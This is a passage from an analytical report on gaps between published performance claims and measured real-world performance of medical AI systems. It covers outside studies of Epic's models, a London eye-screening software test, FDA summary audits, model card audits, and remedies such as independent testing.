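Readers should be equally careful with claims of "no significant difference". *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* reports none in a trial run of 30 live cases. A sample that small contains only a handful of examples of any one disease, so a serious drop in performance could easily go unnoticed.

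The large four-site sepsis study measured each system's AUROC to within about 0.01, but the best and worst differed by 0.10, so a fifth hospital couldn't have predicted its own result from the study.

### Whether outsiders got the same result

Patel and colleagues collected 22 outside studies of Epic's models, which together included more than 2.3 million patients. The studies covered seven models, and Epic had published a figure for six of them that could be compared with the studies' results.

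| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

Measured performance supported the first two claims. The evidence is stronger for the deterioration model because seven studies tested it, although its AUROC ranged from 0.63 in a group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in one hospital's surgical patients. The gap for end-of-life care is partly due to which patients were studied. Two of the three studies included only people with cancer. The third, which covered people aged 65 or over in general, found 0.82, which is still below 0.89 but about halves the gap.

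Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. The objection is reasonable, and the results for the second sepsis model support it, but it doesn't help the hospitals that still run the first model.

Products are harder to compare when each study tests only one. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 vendors of eye-screening software to enter their products in the same test, and eight took part. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the products. They compared the software's answers with those of trained human graders, using images from 202,886 screening visits in London that the vendors had not used for training.

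The eight systems found 95.8% to 99.5% of the most advanced disease, about as much as the human graders who look at the images first. Their sensitivity for all disease serious enough to refer to a hospital ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The English screening programme requires more than 85% from its human graders, so at least one system did not meet that standard.

The systems differed more in false alarms. They flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the visits in which graders had seen no disease, partly because images the software couldn't read also counted as flags. Within a single product, the false alarm rate could vary by as much as 44 percentage points between groups of patients. A buyer who compared only sensitivity could choose software that sends most healthy people for a second look.

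Claims about defences against adversarial inputs have a worse record, and many lost much of their reported protection when other researchers tested them harder.

### What audits of the documents found

These checks are possible only if the developer publishes something to check. In the US, most AI medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to an existing one but does not require a new clinical study showing that it works.

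Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared up to July 2023. They found:

- sensitivity in 24.0% of the summaries
- the number of patients or cases tested in 46.7%
- the number of test sites in 18.4%
- separate results for groups such as women or older patients in 8.7%.

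The first figure slightly overstates the problem, because some devices only measure or sharpen images and have no sensitivity to report. The other figures are harder to excuse. Reporting for more recent devices is not much better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that fewer than one in five of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears).

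Developers who release a model for anyone to download usually document it in a model card, a short description posted with the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded such models on the website Hugging Face. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety information. Much of it was too general to check, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested this or when it happened. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

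*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some evaluation results in over 90% of 100 model cards, and safety evaluations, often superficial, in about 65%. The 90% figure may be high because of which models the researchers picked. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) checked 500 popular models that classify text as positive or negative, and found that about 74% had no details of any evaluation.

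None of these audits counted robustness results separately. *AI Transparency Atlas* uses 11 categories, from licences to interpretability, but none for robustness. The nearest substitute is the number of test sites reported in the FDA summaries. A summary that doesn't mention sites is unlikely to show whether performance held from one hospital to the next, so probably fewer than a fifth of the summaries show this.

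Kadasi and colleagues also ran the models. About 88% of those with a published score did worse than that score on the researchers' data. The average published F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, was 0.74, while the average on 1,000 new Reddit comments was 0.41.

The paper's conclusion that 88% of developers overstated their models' performance is too strong. Most cards didn't identify their test data, so the researchers had to use other texts from a similar field. One of their examples of poor performance is a popular German model that they tested on English tweets. The people who labelled the Reddit comments often disagreed, so no model could have scored close to 1. The results do show that a published score is a bad guide to performance on different text, and that few cards warn about this.

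### Four kinds of gap

The distance between a document and a model's real performance can have at least four causes, and each needs a different response.

| Gap | Clearest case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody required a figure | FDA summaries, 76% of which give no sensitivity | Require publication |
| The developer measured under easy conditions | Epic's first sepsis model, 0.76 to 0.83 claimed and 0.63 measured | Test in the conditions of use |
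| The figure went out of date | An advice chatbot whose made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks | Test again at set times |
| No outsider checked the figure | Epic's second sepsis model, from 2022 until the first outside study in 2025 | Independent testing |

The model cards without scores belong in the first row. The text models with published scores belong in the second, as does an AUROC of 0.86 for sepsis alerts if a hospital reads it as a promise about each alert. Epic's models for readmission, end-of-life care and missed appointments probably belong there too, though differences between patients explain some of the shortfall. The 17 eye-screening vendors that didn't join the London test belong in the fourth row for that test, but some may have been independently tested elsewhere.

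An unchecked figure can still be accurate. Epic's figures for its second sepsis model turned out to be about right, but for about three years a hospital had no way to tell whether they were more reliable than the figures for the first version, which had looked just as good on paper.

The hypothetical X-ray model shows how similar the second and third rows can be. The developer measured 95% on old scanners. If customers already had new scanners at the time, the test was too easy. If the new scanners came later, as they did at this hospital, the test was fair but the figure went out of date. A broader test before release would have prevented only the first problem.

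### Independent tests, disclosure, incident reports and audits

Publishing results is the easiest remedy, since the developer already has them. Practice can change quite fast. Lin and colleagues found that 28.4% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had test data online, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones. But the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4% over the same period, so companies don't necessarily become more open about everything. A rule that only required "performance data" would also let each company pick its most flattering measure. It would work better if it required the version, the threshold, the patients, the number of cases, the interval and the result at the worst site.

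Independent testing addresses more of the problem but costs more. The London eye-screening test needed 1.2 million images, a secure server and money from the health service and two charities. Rudnicka says the vendors first received 6,268 sample images to confirm that their software gave the same outputs on the researchers' system. The vendors had 15 months to submit their software. The images dated from 2021 and 2022, and the results came out in 2025, when some vendors may have been selling newer versions.

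Participation was voluntary, so a vendor that expected to do badly could opt out. A large buyer could fix this by refusing to consider products that hadn't been through the test. Small companies might then struggle with the extra work, unless the buyer paid for it.

A hospital can also test a model itself. At the hypothetical hospital, where 2% of scans show disease, a test with 200 diseased cases would need about 10,000 past scans. Rereading them at three minutes each would take a radiologist 500 hours. Using the existing reports would take far less time, but the test would count as healthy any scan on which the radiologists originally missed disease. The hospital could also pool cases with other hospitals, or run the model silently before using it, as in Massachusetts.

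Incident reports cost little and can reveal problems that no one thought to test, but they are poor at revealing wrong answers. The 691 FDA-cleared devices had 489 reported incidents, 458 of them malfunctions. Lin and colleagues give an example of a recall for each of the 40 recalled devices, and only one example mentions low sensitivity. A reporting system would catch more wrong answers if hospitals had to compare a sample of the model's answers with later diagnoses and report the result, whether or not anything seemed wrong.

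Required audits can make sure that somebody does this work, but it is less clear whether they lead to better models. The products in the London test either had a CE mark or were waiting for one, and their false alarm rates still ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. The test had no group of uncertified products for comparison, so the mark may have kept out worse ones. About half of the FDA summaries mentioned compliance with international safety standards, mostly electrical and software ones, but Lin and colleagues didn't examine whether those devices performed better. None of these studies compares the robustness of models from developers with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and CEDAR-42001 scored an invented company's records, not its models.

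The main objection to any required test is that companies will learn to pass it. They can do this without cheating. Suppose a public test has 200 diseased scans and a pass mark of 92%, and a developer tries 20 versions of a model whose true sensitivity is 90%. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will probably score about 94% by luck. The developer can then release that version with an accurate test report, although it will miss about one in ten patients with the disease.

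Testers can make this much harder by keeping the scans secret, limiting the number of attempts and replacing the scans regularly. In the London test, the vendors never saw the human graders' answers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for wrong labels or missing groups of patients. Replacing the scans is expensive, mainly because the new ones must be labelled.

Training a model to do well on a particular test can be useful. If the test included scans from every common type of scanner, a developer that trained its model to do well on all of them would have solved the hospital's problem. Such training is harmful when the model learns to use details that have nothing to do with disease, such as the label in the corner of an image. A hospital can guard against that by adding a few hundred of its own recent scans to the official test, since no developer could have prepared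 for those.
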